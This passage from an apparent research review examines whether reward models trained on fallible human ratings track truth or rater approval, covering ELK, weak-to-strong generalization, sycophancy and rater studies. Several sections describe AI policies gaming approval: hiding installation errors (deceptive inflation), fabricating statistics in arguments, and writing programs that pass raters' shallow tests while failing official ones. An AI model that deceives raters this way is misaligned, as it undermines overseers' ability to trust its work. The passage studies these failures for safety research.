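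In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe two such rules with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computations to forecast the misleading picture. Developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which has access to those computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple situations in which people can tell what happened.

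The developers hope to get a direct translator, a reporter that puts the predictor's understanding into human terms. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and answers with that. If the people labeling the training examples never make a mistake, both reporters give the same answers on those examples and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when a theft fools the camera, in which case the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

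A reward model that works like a direct translator tracks the truth, and one that works like a human simulator tracks what raters endorse. Training is not certain to produce either one. Christiano and colleagues looked for any plausible case in which a training method fails, so their counterexamples show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

When raters make mistakes, training can favour a reward model that copies them over one that follows the truth, but shared errors and guesses have different effects. On a pair where 35% of raters are right, a model that still scored the right answer 1.39 higher would have an average loss of 1.12, while one that copied the raters would have 0.65, so training favours the copy. On a pair where 56% are right, the lowest loss comes from a small lead for the right answer, and a model that follows the truth can reach it just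 by being less confident. A model that copies the raters can't do better by predicting individual guesses, because nothing in the question reveals which answer a guessing rater will pick.

Christiano and colleagues therefore worry most about systematic errors. In principle, any such error lets the human simulator reach a lower loss than the direct translator, but they expect training to tolerate some errors if the network already tends towards direct translation. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to teach it the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would do no harm. They also suggest penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, and having an AI critic point out how a label might be mistaken.

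Building in a preference for direct translation would be better, but this has proved hard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, on the theory that a simulator ignores much of what the predictor represents. A simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person might imagine behind the video. Its answers would then be harder to predict but no more honest.

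### Errors that are easy to imitate

Experiments are needed to settle which rule a real network learns. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model in place of the fallible rater. They trained it on gold labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on gold labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on gold labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model trained on the small model's labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

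The large models almost always beat the small models that supervised them. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest often recovered more than half of the gap between its supervisor and the same large model trained on gold labels. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the figure was only about 10%, and it almost never exceeded 20%. That result is less alarming for preference training than it looks, because the gold labels here were human preferences. The 10% measures how well a large model recovers what people prefer from a small model's poor imitation of it, and the raters' own mistakes count as correct.

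The large models did copy some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors' labels more often than those labels were right. When the supervisor was much smaller than the model it trained, the model's accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. But larger models copied fewer of the errors, even though training pushed them to reproduce every label.

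The researchers suspected that this depended on how easily the student could predict the mistakes. They tested the idea on science questions, using simple classifiers that took the numbers inside a language model as input.

| Source of the wrong labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A supervisor that used some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly | Hardly more accurate than the supervisor |
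| Random flips, with the same overall accuracy | Much more accurate than the labels |
| A reproducible supervisor plus random flips | Close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips |

The last row is the closest to a group in which some raters guess and others share a mistake. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-improving vision-language models, cites earlier theory that label errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged up to substantial error rates, whereas errors concentrated on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its failures.

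Burns and colleagues also made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding its answer to the end of every question. The large student model then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With an extra training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers, it recovered only about 5%. On the original tasks, the same term had raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

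Human misconceptions may be easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's mistakes, because they fill the text on which language models train. A model trained on thousands of pages about the dangers of hydrofluoric acid may easily predict that people will call it the stronger acid. Burns and colleagues name this as one of the main differences between their experiments and the problem they care about, and they expect future models to be very good at imitating people. Random guesses about an unfamiliar reaction mechanism are much harder to imitate. The experiments therefore give more reason for optimism about raters who guess than about raters who are misled.

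### When disagreement with the labels is a gain

A theorem supports part of this picture. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) ask how much better than its supervisor a student must be. They measure the difference between two sets of predictions by the average squared distance between them, and call the difference between the student and the labels it trained on the misfit. Under their assumptions,

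$$\text{student's true error} \le \text{supervisor's true error} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student ends up 0.08 away from the supervisor's labels, the student's own error is at most 0.12. We can picture the functions that the student can learn as a convex region, with the true function inside it and the supervisor's labels outside. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest to the labels, and that point is closer than the labels are to every point in the region, including the true function.

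Scattered guesses lie far outside the region, so the student fits them badly and gains a lot. A false belief that the student can express perfectly lies inside it, so the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. This matches the first row of the table above.

The theorem makes two demanding assumptions. The student must be able to represent the truth, at least approximately, and it must find the best fit within a convex set of functions, which is realistic when training adjusts only a network's last layer. The theorem also uses squared error, while reward models use the logarithmic loss of the Bradley-Terry formula. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses a different mathematical framework to show that a student trained on a supervisor's biased labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels it gets. The two results are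 compatible because a student can improve on its supervisor without reaching the right answer.

Later work has looked for ways to discount bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of a weak teacher's labels deserve trust. According to the paper, students of weak supervisors still trail models trained on gold labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student typically gives the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one it is. This could help when raters make different mistakes, but less so when they all make the same one. The supervisors in this study are again models standing in for people. Burns and colleagues had suggested getting labels from third-grade schoolchildren, which would replace simulated errors with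 human ones.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be misled because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches in that case. The rater reasons sensibly but sees only a partial record of what an AI agent did, such as a log file. The rater infers what probably happened from each of two logs and compares them by how good those events would be. The reward model is trained as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each course of events looks to the rater. The best policy under that reward is the one that looks best to the rater.

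For any policy, let $J$ be its true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent value. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened (counting zero where there is no overestimate) and $E^-$ the average underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-.$$

If neither the truly best policy nor the one that looks best is best by both standards, moving from the first to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ therefore grows, so $E^+$ must rise, $E^-$ must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in $E^+$ deceptive inflation, since the policy gains approval by making raters overestimate it. They call the fall in $E^-$ overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to show raters how well it is doing. Their proof requires that the same events always produce the same log.

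An example with invented numbers shows how deceptive inflation raises an agent's rating. An agent tries to install a piece of software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user doesn't know about it. A log that doesn't mention the installation could also mean that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. A trusting rater puts a 20% chance on a hidden failure and so values such a log at −1.2.

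| | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt the installation and show any error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attempt the installation and hide any error | 0 | 2.4 |

In this example, training favours hiding the errors. It would favour showing them only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed a failure. But in another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a rater who is too sceptical of silence teaches the agent to produce long logs that nobody wants to read.

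Lang and colleagues show that developers may be unable to correct for what raters cannot see, even with perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs. If two sequences of events always leave the same log, developers can learn from the comparisons only the average of their values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each sequence is. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers acknowledge that one of these successes was luck.

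The theory fits QuALITY's hurried readers almost literally, since they see only part of the story. It fits the acid question less well, because a lay rater can read the whole answer but lacks the chemistry to judge it. The algebra still applies to right-or-wrong verdicts, whether raters approve a wrong answer out of ignorance or because a log is missing. $E^+$ is then the share of a policy's answers that are wrong but accepted.

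### What a sound test needs

A reward model may prefer the lay answer to an expert question because it learned that preference from its raters, because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the right answer, or because it scores longer answers higher. A sound test of the first explanation has to rule out the other two.

Before preference training, researchers can check that the network knows the answers by asking it each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and keeping only the questions it reliably gets right. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) automate a similar step in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a classifier to identify the questions that a strong model can answer. They use the classifier to decide when the model's own labels should replace the weak supervisor's, and report that it generalizes to other tasks and levels of difficulty.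 Researchers who used it to select test questions would need to check it against gold labels, because a model can be confidently wrong.

The right and wrong answers should also match in length, tone and layout. Comparing a short and a long version of each would show whether the reward model simply scores longer answers higher.

Separating guessing from shared errors takes many ratings of the exact answers that the reward model will see. With 100 ratings of a pair, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a true accuracy of 35% would be clearly distinguishable from 50%. With 30 ratings, the two would often be hard to tell apart. Researchers should choose the misleading pairs using one group's votes and measure $p$ using another group's, since some pairs will look misleading only because the first group happened to guess wrong.

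Even after all this, a reward model may make the same errors as the raters without having learned them from the raters. A question may be hard for people and networks in the same way, or the network may have learned the misconception in pretraining. The most informative check is to change the raters' errors and see whether the model's errors change with them.

Researchers could do this at modest cost with QuALITY's stories. One group of raters could read only the first half of each story and another only the second half. Some questions would mislead one group but not the other. For example, if a character seems to die early on but turns up alive near the end, a question about the character's fate could mislead the first group only. Researchers would then train two copies of the same network, one on each group's choices, and test both on new stories with the full text in the prompt.

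| If the reward model | Trained on first-half readers, it errs where | Trained on second-half readers, it errs where |
|---|---|---|
| follows its raters | the opening is misleading | the ending is misleading |
| follows the truth | few questions of either sort | few questions of either sort |
| errs for some other reason | the question is hard for the network | the same questions are hard |

The two groups of raters need similar overall accuracy, or one copy may do worse simply because more of its labels are wrong. A third copy, trained on gold labels randomly flipped at the raters' error rate, would show how much damage wrong labels do when they follow no pattern. The test stories must be new, because a network can memorise its raters' mistakes on old ones without learning any general rule about what people believe. Two training runs on identical data also differ by chance, so researchers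 would have to repeat each run several times before attributing a difference to the raters.

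## Do reward models choose the right answer where lay raters do not?

Reward models sometimes choose the right answer where lay raters do not, but on the hardest questions they beat chance by only a small margin. On GPQA, reward models from 2024 preferred a right answer to a wrong one only slightly more often than chance, and a strong one from 2025 did so about two-thirds of the time. Most of the evidence is better explained by the models not knowing the science, or knowing it but not using it when judging, than by their having learned their raters' mistakes.

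### Scores on GPQA pairs

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict how good a policy a reward model would produce, using tests that take little compute. One part of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, measures the reward model's agreement with 16,038 votes from the Arena website. The other measures its correctness on questions from five existing collections, including GPQA, MATH (mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge).

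For the correctness part, four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, answered up to 500 questions per collection, 32 times each, and a program marked every answer. The researchers generally dropped a question if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers to it were right, and kept up to 128 questions per model. From each question they drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer, or roughly 2,500 pairs for GPQA. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so neither has the advantage of coming from a model that writes better. The errors are also the models' own, unlike the planted ones in FindTheFlaws.

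| Share of pairs in which the right answer wins | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Nine trained reward models | 0.53–0.59 | 0.54–0.77 |
| Three language models prompted to act as judges | 0.53–0.63 | 0.57–0.81 |
| A baseline that scores answers by length alone | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The standard error on GPQA is about 1 to 2 percentage points, depending on how similar the five pairs from each question are. A score of 0.53 is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, while 0.59 is clearly better. Length does not explain the GPQA scores above 0.5, because the length baseline does no better than chance there. Length can matter a great deal in other subjects, however, and on the programming questions the same baseline scored 0.31 and one trained reward model scored 0.44. A reward model can therefore score below chance even in a subject where nobody has shown that raters hold a false belief.

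### Do GPQA scores predict what people like?

Frick and colleagues then trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B by direct preference optimization on the same 8,000 prompts, using a different reward model to choose the preferred answers for each copy. Visitors to Arena compared these copies and three unmodified Llama models in 12,190 blind votes.

GPQA accuracy predicted these votes poorly. The nine models' published GPQA accuracies and Arena ratings have a correlation of about 0.15, compared with 0.49 for MMLU-Pro and 0.75 for MATH. With only nine models, the true correlation for GPQA could be anywhere from clearly negative to strongly positive. The GPQA scores also lie within six points of one another, which makes any relationship with the ratings hard to detect.

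We should expect a weak relationship anyway. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Arena users and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH, so graduate-level science could have little effect on the result. The votes also measure approval, and most visitors could not have checked an answer to a graduate-level science question. A reward model's accuracy in predicting other people's votes was a better guide to the final ratings than its accuracy on questions with known answers. A developer who chose reward models by their effect on Arena ratings would have little reason to prefer one that picks the right answers in graduate chemistry.

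### Ignorance or imitation

The trained reward models' GPQA scores cluster around 0.56, which is also the estimated pair accuracy of GPQA's non-experts if they mostly guess. This match alone does not show that the reward models have learned to choose as those raters do.

But two judges can be equally accurate and still often disagree. If each is right 56% of the time, independently of the other, they choose the same answer on $0.56^2 + 0.44^2 = 51\%$ of pairs, whereas a judge and its copy would agree on every pair. Frick and colleagues did not ask lay people to judge the GPQA pairs, so their data cannot show whether reward models are closer to copying lay raters or to judging independently of them. The data also cannot show whether models that average near 50% score far below 50% on the pairs that mislead most raters, as we would expect if they imitate those raters.

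Even a good judge may score close to chance on some of the pairs if it assesses the reasoning without working out the answer itself. A model that guesses among four options will get about 8 of its 32 answers right, well within the 10% and 90% limits, and the reasoning behind its right answers will be no better than the reasoning behind its wrong ones. The limits were partly meant to exclude lucky answers with nonsensical explanations, but they are too loose to do this for a four-option question.

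*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving a verdict, can answer the questions they judge. Each model answered a question and, separately, judged a pair of answers to it from Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers also repeated the judging with the correct answer in the prompt.

| GPQA results | Answers the question correctly | Picks the right answer from the pair | Picks it when given the correct answer | Misjudges the pair despite answering correctly |
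|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.0% | 51.0% | 75.2% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 46.1% | 56.3% | 92.8% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.7% | 66.0% | 92.6% | 24.5% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.1% | 68.2% | 94.7% | 24.1% |

The first three rows show general models instructed to judge. The last shows a reward model, RM-R1 for short, built by training the model above it on preference data.

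The models' lack of knowledge explains much of the result. RM-R1 picked the right answer in 76% of pairs when it could answer the question itself. Its overall score implies that it did so in about 48% of pairs when it could not, which is roughly chance. The two Qwen2.5 models could answer fewer than half of the questions, so their near-chance scores as judges are unsurprising.

It does not explain everything, because RM-R1 also misjudged 24% of the pairs for questions it had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were guesses. If RM-R1 picks one of the four options at random whenever it can't work out the answer, it answered about 63% of the questions correctly without guessing and another 9% by guessing. Even if it judged the pairs for the guessed questions no better than a coin toss, it still misjudged about 20% of the pairs for questions it answered correctly without guessing.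 Some of these errors may also be due to chance, since each model's output varies from one run to the next.

Sun and colleagues give an example of a model misjudging answers to a question it can solve. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of $y = 3f(2x) + 1$, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on $y = f(x)$. Since $f(8) = 2$, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly when it had to answer the question itself. As a judge, it approved the steps of an answer that arrived at 4 and marked the correct answer as wrong. There is no popular misconception about this question, and the model seems to have followed the wrong answer's steps without checking them.

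Training can reduce such failures. Sun and colleagues required the same model to solve each problem before judging it, and rewarded both correct solutions and correct verdicts. On GPQA, the share of answerable questions that it misjudged fell from 44.5% to 32.5%. This suggests, but does not establish, that the model had not already been working out the right answer while judging and then choosing whatever raters would like. If it had, rewarding correct solutions should have made less difference, but the reward for correct verdicts may also have contributed to the drop.

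Comparing the last two rows of the table gives more direct evidence about imitation. Preference training raised the model's accuracy as a judge from 66.0% to 68.2% and barely changed how often it misjudged answerable questions. This comparison gives no sign that preference data taught a capable network to favour false science, though it is also unclear whether the data contained any.

Giving a model the correct answer raises its accuracy considerably, but this does not show whether the model tracks the truth or what raters would endorse, because a lay rater with the answer key would also choose the right answer.

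Telling them apart would require lay votes on the same pairs and, as in the proposed experiment with half-read stories, retraining on ratings from people who make different errors. Sun and colleagues ran only the comparison of answering with judging, and no published study appears to have added the lay votes.

### Newer reward models and better-informed raters

Reasoning before judging helps reward models choose the right answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons first did about as well as an older 27-billion-parameter reward model, or better, in all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro. Sun and colleagues found that the same reasoning model picked the right answer in 66.4% of GPQA pairs.

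Reward models that output a score directly have improved as well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a series of them on 26 million public comparisons, filtered and corrected with help from human annotators and language models. One with only 8 billion parameters averages 83.4% on the five correctness collections of Preference Proxy Evaluations, compared with 69% for the best trained reward model in the original 2024 results.

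GPQA is the only benchmark for which Liu and colleagues show how accuracy changes under best-of-N sampling (drawing N answers and keeping the one that scores highest). Accuracy kept rising with N for every model in the series except the one with 1.7 billion parameters. On average, then, correct answers scored higher. The GPQA questions had been public for about two years by then, so it would be worth checking the 26 million comparisons for overlap before crediting these models with much knowledge of science.

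Reward models score well above chance on less specialised questions. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from ordinary users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the 21 leading models listed in the paper score between 67% and 87%. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, so the labels depend on those models' accuracy. Still, the result fits the view that reward models choose the accurate answer when they have learned the relevant facts.

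Liu and colleagues also came close to running the most informative kind of test, in which only the raters' knowledge changes. They had the same annotators judge three comparable sets of answers under different conditions, then added each set to the training data of an existing reward model. The model's average benchmark score was 71.0 before the additions.

| What the annotators had | Average score after training |
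|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a checking procedure | 74.2 |

Better-informed raters produced a better reward model. The three datasets were not perfectly matched, and results could differ by up to 0.6 points even with the same kind of labels, so only the gain in the last row is large. That gain may come partly from the language models as well as from the annotators' own research. The average also covers many skills besides factual knowledge. The paper does not report whether the reward model trained on unaided judgements repeated the annotators' particular mistakes, so we know that poor labels reduce accuracy, but not whether the reward model learned which falsehoods people believe.

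None of the models in Sun and colleagues' GPQA tests could answer much more than 70% of the questions, so lack of knowledge is a better explanation for their errors than it would be for those of a reward model built on one of today's leading models.

### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions give a more direct test than GPQA because raters are more likely to make the same errors about them. In the best-known experiment, Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). It had learned what counts as helpful from human judgements and what counts as harmless from AI judgements.

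The researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the others. In each prompt a user states the misconception and asks for a comment, and there were three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, written by a person, which gives no details
- a full correction, written by a model, which explains why the user is wrong
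- a sycophantic reply, which agrees with the user and which a reward model had selected as the best of 4,096 attempts

The reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence that it prefers falsehoods, because the sycophantic reply was polished and included an argument, while the bare correction was only a brief statement. The model usually preferred the full correction to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest group of misconceptions it chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

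Five crowd workers without internet access also judged each pair of a full correction and a sycophantic reply. They had not stated the misconception themselves, so they had no position to defend. They too usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

Sharma and colleagues then had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the reward model picked one. In the hardest group, the chosen reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always prefers a truthful reply would have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because some misconceptions had no truthful reply among the 4,096. Overall, the reward model's choices were still less sycophantic than replies picked at random. A scorer that rewarded only agreement with the user would have chosen more sycophantic replies than random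 selection.

The results for the hardest group are difficult to interpret because the researchers measured difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each misconception was to be true. The hardest group contains the misconceptions to which it gave the highest probabilities. The reward model used to train Claude 2 may well have similar gaps in its knowledge, and it may have chosen the false reply for that reason. Claude 2 also judged whether each selected reply refuted the misconception, and it would be least reliable on these items. Crowd workers also did worse on harder items, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their errors from the effect of the reward model's gaps in knowledge.

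A better design would hold the model's knowledge constant. Researchers could use only misconceptions that the network classifies as false with high confidence, and compare those that most people believe with those that few people believe. If the reward model erred more often on the widely believed ones, gaps in its knowledge could not easily explain the difference.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the reward model had some information about which replies were true that it did not fully use by default. The researchers added a short exchange before the conversation, in which the user asks for truthful replies and the assistant agrees to give them. The reward model then selected truthful replies more often, although its weights had not changed. This does not establish that raters' mistakes had caused the model to underuse that information, because the added exchange may simply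 have specified which of several good qualities to look for.

Raters somewhat favored replies that agreed with the user. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public preference data for 23 features, and estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of winning. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. In the earlier equation for a reward model's score, data like these would make both $a$ and $b$ positive.

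### Experts and crowd workers

If lay raters and experts judge the same answers, we can test which group a model agrees with more. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) does this with MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In 2,885 cases, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases.

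The 9.2% figure could arise by chance, because each group had only two raters. Suppose that every rater, expert or not, has an 82% chance of choosing the better answer in each comparison. Ignoring ties, when both groups are unanimous, they would choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. That much noise is plausible, because the two experts disagreed with each other on about half of all comparisons. Finding out how much of the 9.2% reflects expertise would require comparing one pair of crowd workers with another pair.

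Jha also had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons, showing each pair of answers in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowd's majority than with the experts'.

| Judge | Lead for the crowd, consistent verdicts only | Lead for the crowd, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

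The middle column leaves out comparisons where a judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. The last column comes from Jha's main analysis, chosen in advance. In that analysis, two of the three leads are not clearly different from zero.

Endorsement-tracking predicts a lead for the crowd, but this result is only loosely related to the question about false answers. MultiPref consists of general chat prompts, many of which have no single correct answer, so an expert's preference is not a gold label. The judges were general models following instructions, and Jha did not train a reward model on either group's votes. The study is also the work of one researcher. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's preferences from their own preference training, since developers often pay crowd workers for such data. Jha could not test this without knowing what data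 the developers had used.

### Biases that raters do not share

If reward models only copied raters, they would have no biases that raters lack. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) looked for such biases using pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

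The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs each for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% of the pairs for list structure. Across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was considerably more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The result was different for flattery, where the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. Three general models prompted to act as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace a trained reward model with a prompted judge may therefore get more flattery than raters would have chosen.

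These results count against the idea that a reward model predicts the majority's choice on every pair, but they do not show that its biases come from somewhere other than raters' votes. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that fitted this share exactly would score the answer with jargon $\ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18$ higher. If the answers were otherwise equal, the model would choose the one with jargon every time, while raters would choose it only slightly more than half the time. A reward model can therefore appear to exaggerate raters' bias even when it fits their votes accurately.

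This explanation is less convincing for vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that raters tended to favour list structure and jargon in the training data, but do not report the same for vagueness. Some of the votes, and so some of the bias, may also have come from other models rather than people. Liu and colleagues, whose company released the collection, describe the data behind the company's earlier reward models as a mixture of human preferences and synthetic data.

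When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which a jargon-filled or vague answer loses, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, with almost no loss on a general benchmark. The researchers needed only to recognise jargon and vagueness to write these pairs. Using the same method to correct a reward model that favours hydrofluoric acid would take someone who already knows which acid is stronger.

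## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

A policy trained on approval can earn more of it by being right more often, but also by making its mistakes easier to accept. Suppose that a share $w$ of its answers are wrong, and that raters accept a share $f$ of the wrong answers (the false positive rate) and a share $t$ of the right ones. Its approval is then

$$A = (1-w)\,t + w f.$$

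Developers want any rise in $A$ to come from a fall in $w$, but they can't tell from $A$ alone whether $f$ rose instead. To find out, they need people to judge the policy's answers to questions with gold labels, both before and after training.

### Before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran this comparison on reading questions and programming problems. For reading, they used QuALITY and kept two options per question, the right answer and the wrong option with the most votes. A model built from Llama 2 7B chose an option and wrote an argument for it. For programming, they used DeepSeek-Coder 7B and APPS, a collection of difficult coding exercises. They first trained both models on example answers.

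The researchers then trained the policies against three automatic substitutes for human approval. Two were reward models for reading. One was trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, collected for earlier research on debate, and the other on 38,716 comparisons by Arena visitors, on any subject. The third substitute, for programming, was the crude check on the two easiest official tests.

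The team hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. It kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people who were often wrong and especially those who agreed with whatever the model wrote. For programming it hired 20 students and kept 10, dropping some whose verdicts looked as if ChatGPT had written them. The raters had three minutes per reading question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

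Each task had 250 questions. Raters gave their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-step scale, and only 75% or 100% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training, and no rater saw the same question twice. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, they earned between $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence and $9 for a correct one.

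| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on QuALITY verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, but the false positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Raters accepted at least 1.5 times as many wrong answers as before.

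Wen and colleagues counted false positives only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, $f$ could rise even if no answer became more persuasive, because a policy that corrected its obvious mistakes would be left with the subtle ones, which raters miss more often. The restriction works especially well for the reading task, where each question has only two options. Both versions of the policy must have picked the same wrong answer, so only the argument for it can have changed. The restriction also leaves a small sample of about 100 questions in each setting. If each answer received one verdict, the 18-point rise for programs would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the rises for reading would be about 3.5.

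The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than chance. With about half of the answers wrong, a 24-point rise in $f$ should by itself have raised approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. If those false positives are typical, raters must also have accepted fewer of the right answers. The arguments seem to have made raters worse at recognizing both right and wrong answers, rather than just making every answer sound better.

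### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before training, the reading policy's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and many cited irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, the arguments defended one option throughout, and their causal errors were harder to spot. The policy invented evidence before and after training, but the evidence it invented afterward was more convincing. In an argument about open-access publishing, it quoted statistics that Wen and colleagues class as fabricated, and the rater's written explanation gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Other arguments used real quotations that seemed to support the wrong option when taken out of context.

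Wrong programs from the untrained policy typically failed the first test that a rater wrote, while those from the trained policy could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. For one problem, only the trained policy's program passed all the rater's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained policy's program passed 58.3%. The trained policy also wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated nesting. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the policy had been rewarded for passing simple tests.

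Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% and 76% in the two reading settings and 90% in programming, though with only ten programmers the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049). Raters also didn't put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

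Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the substitutes for approval. The reward did not encourage the reading policy to write good arguments, so its arguments were generally unconvincing and raters often chose "not sure". On programs, raters became more confident and better calibrated. This control suggests that the persuasive errors came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

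### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reports that after training, the reading policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B to 88.5% of the questions. When the right answers are evenly split between two options, such a policy will be right about half the time whatever the story says.

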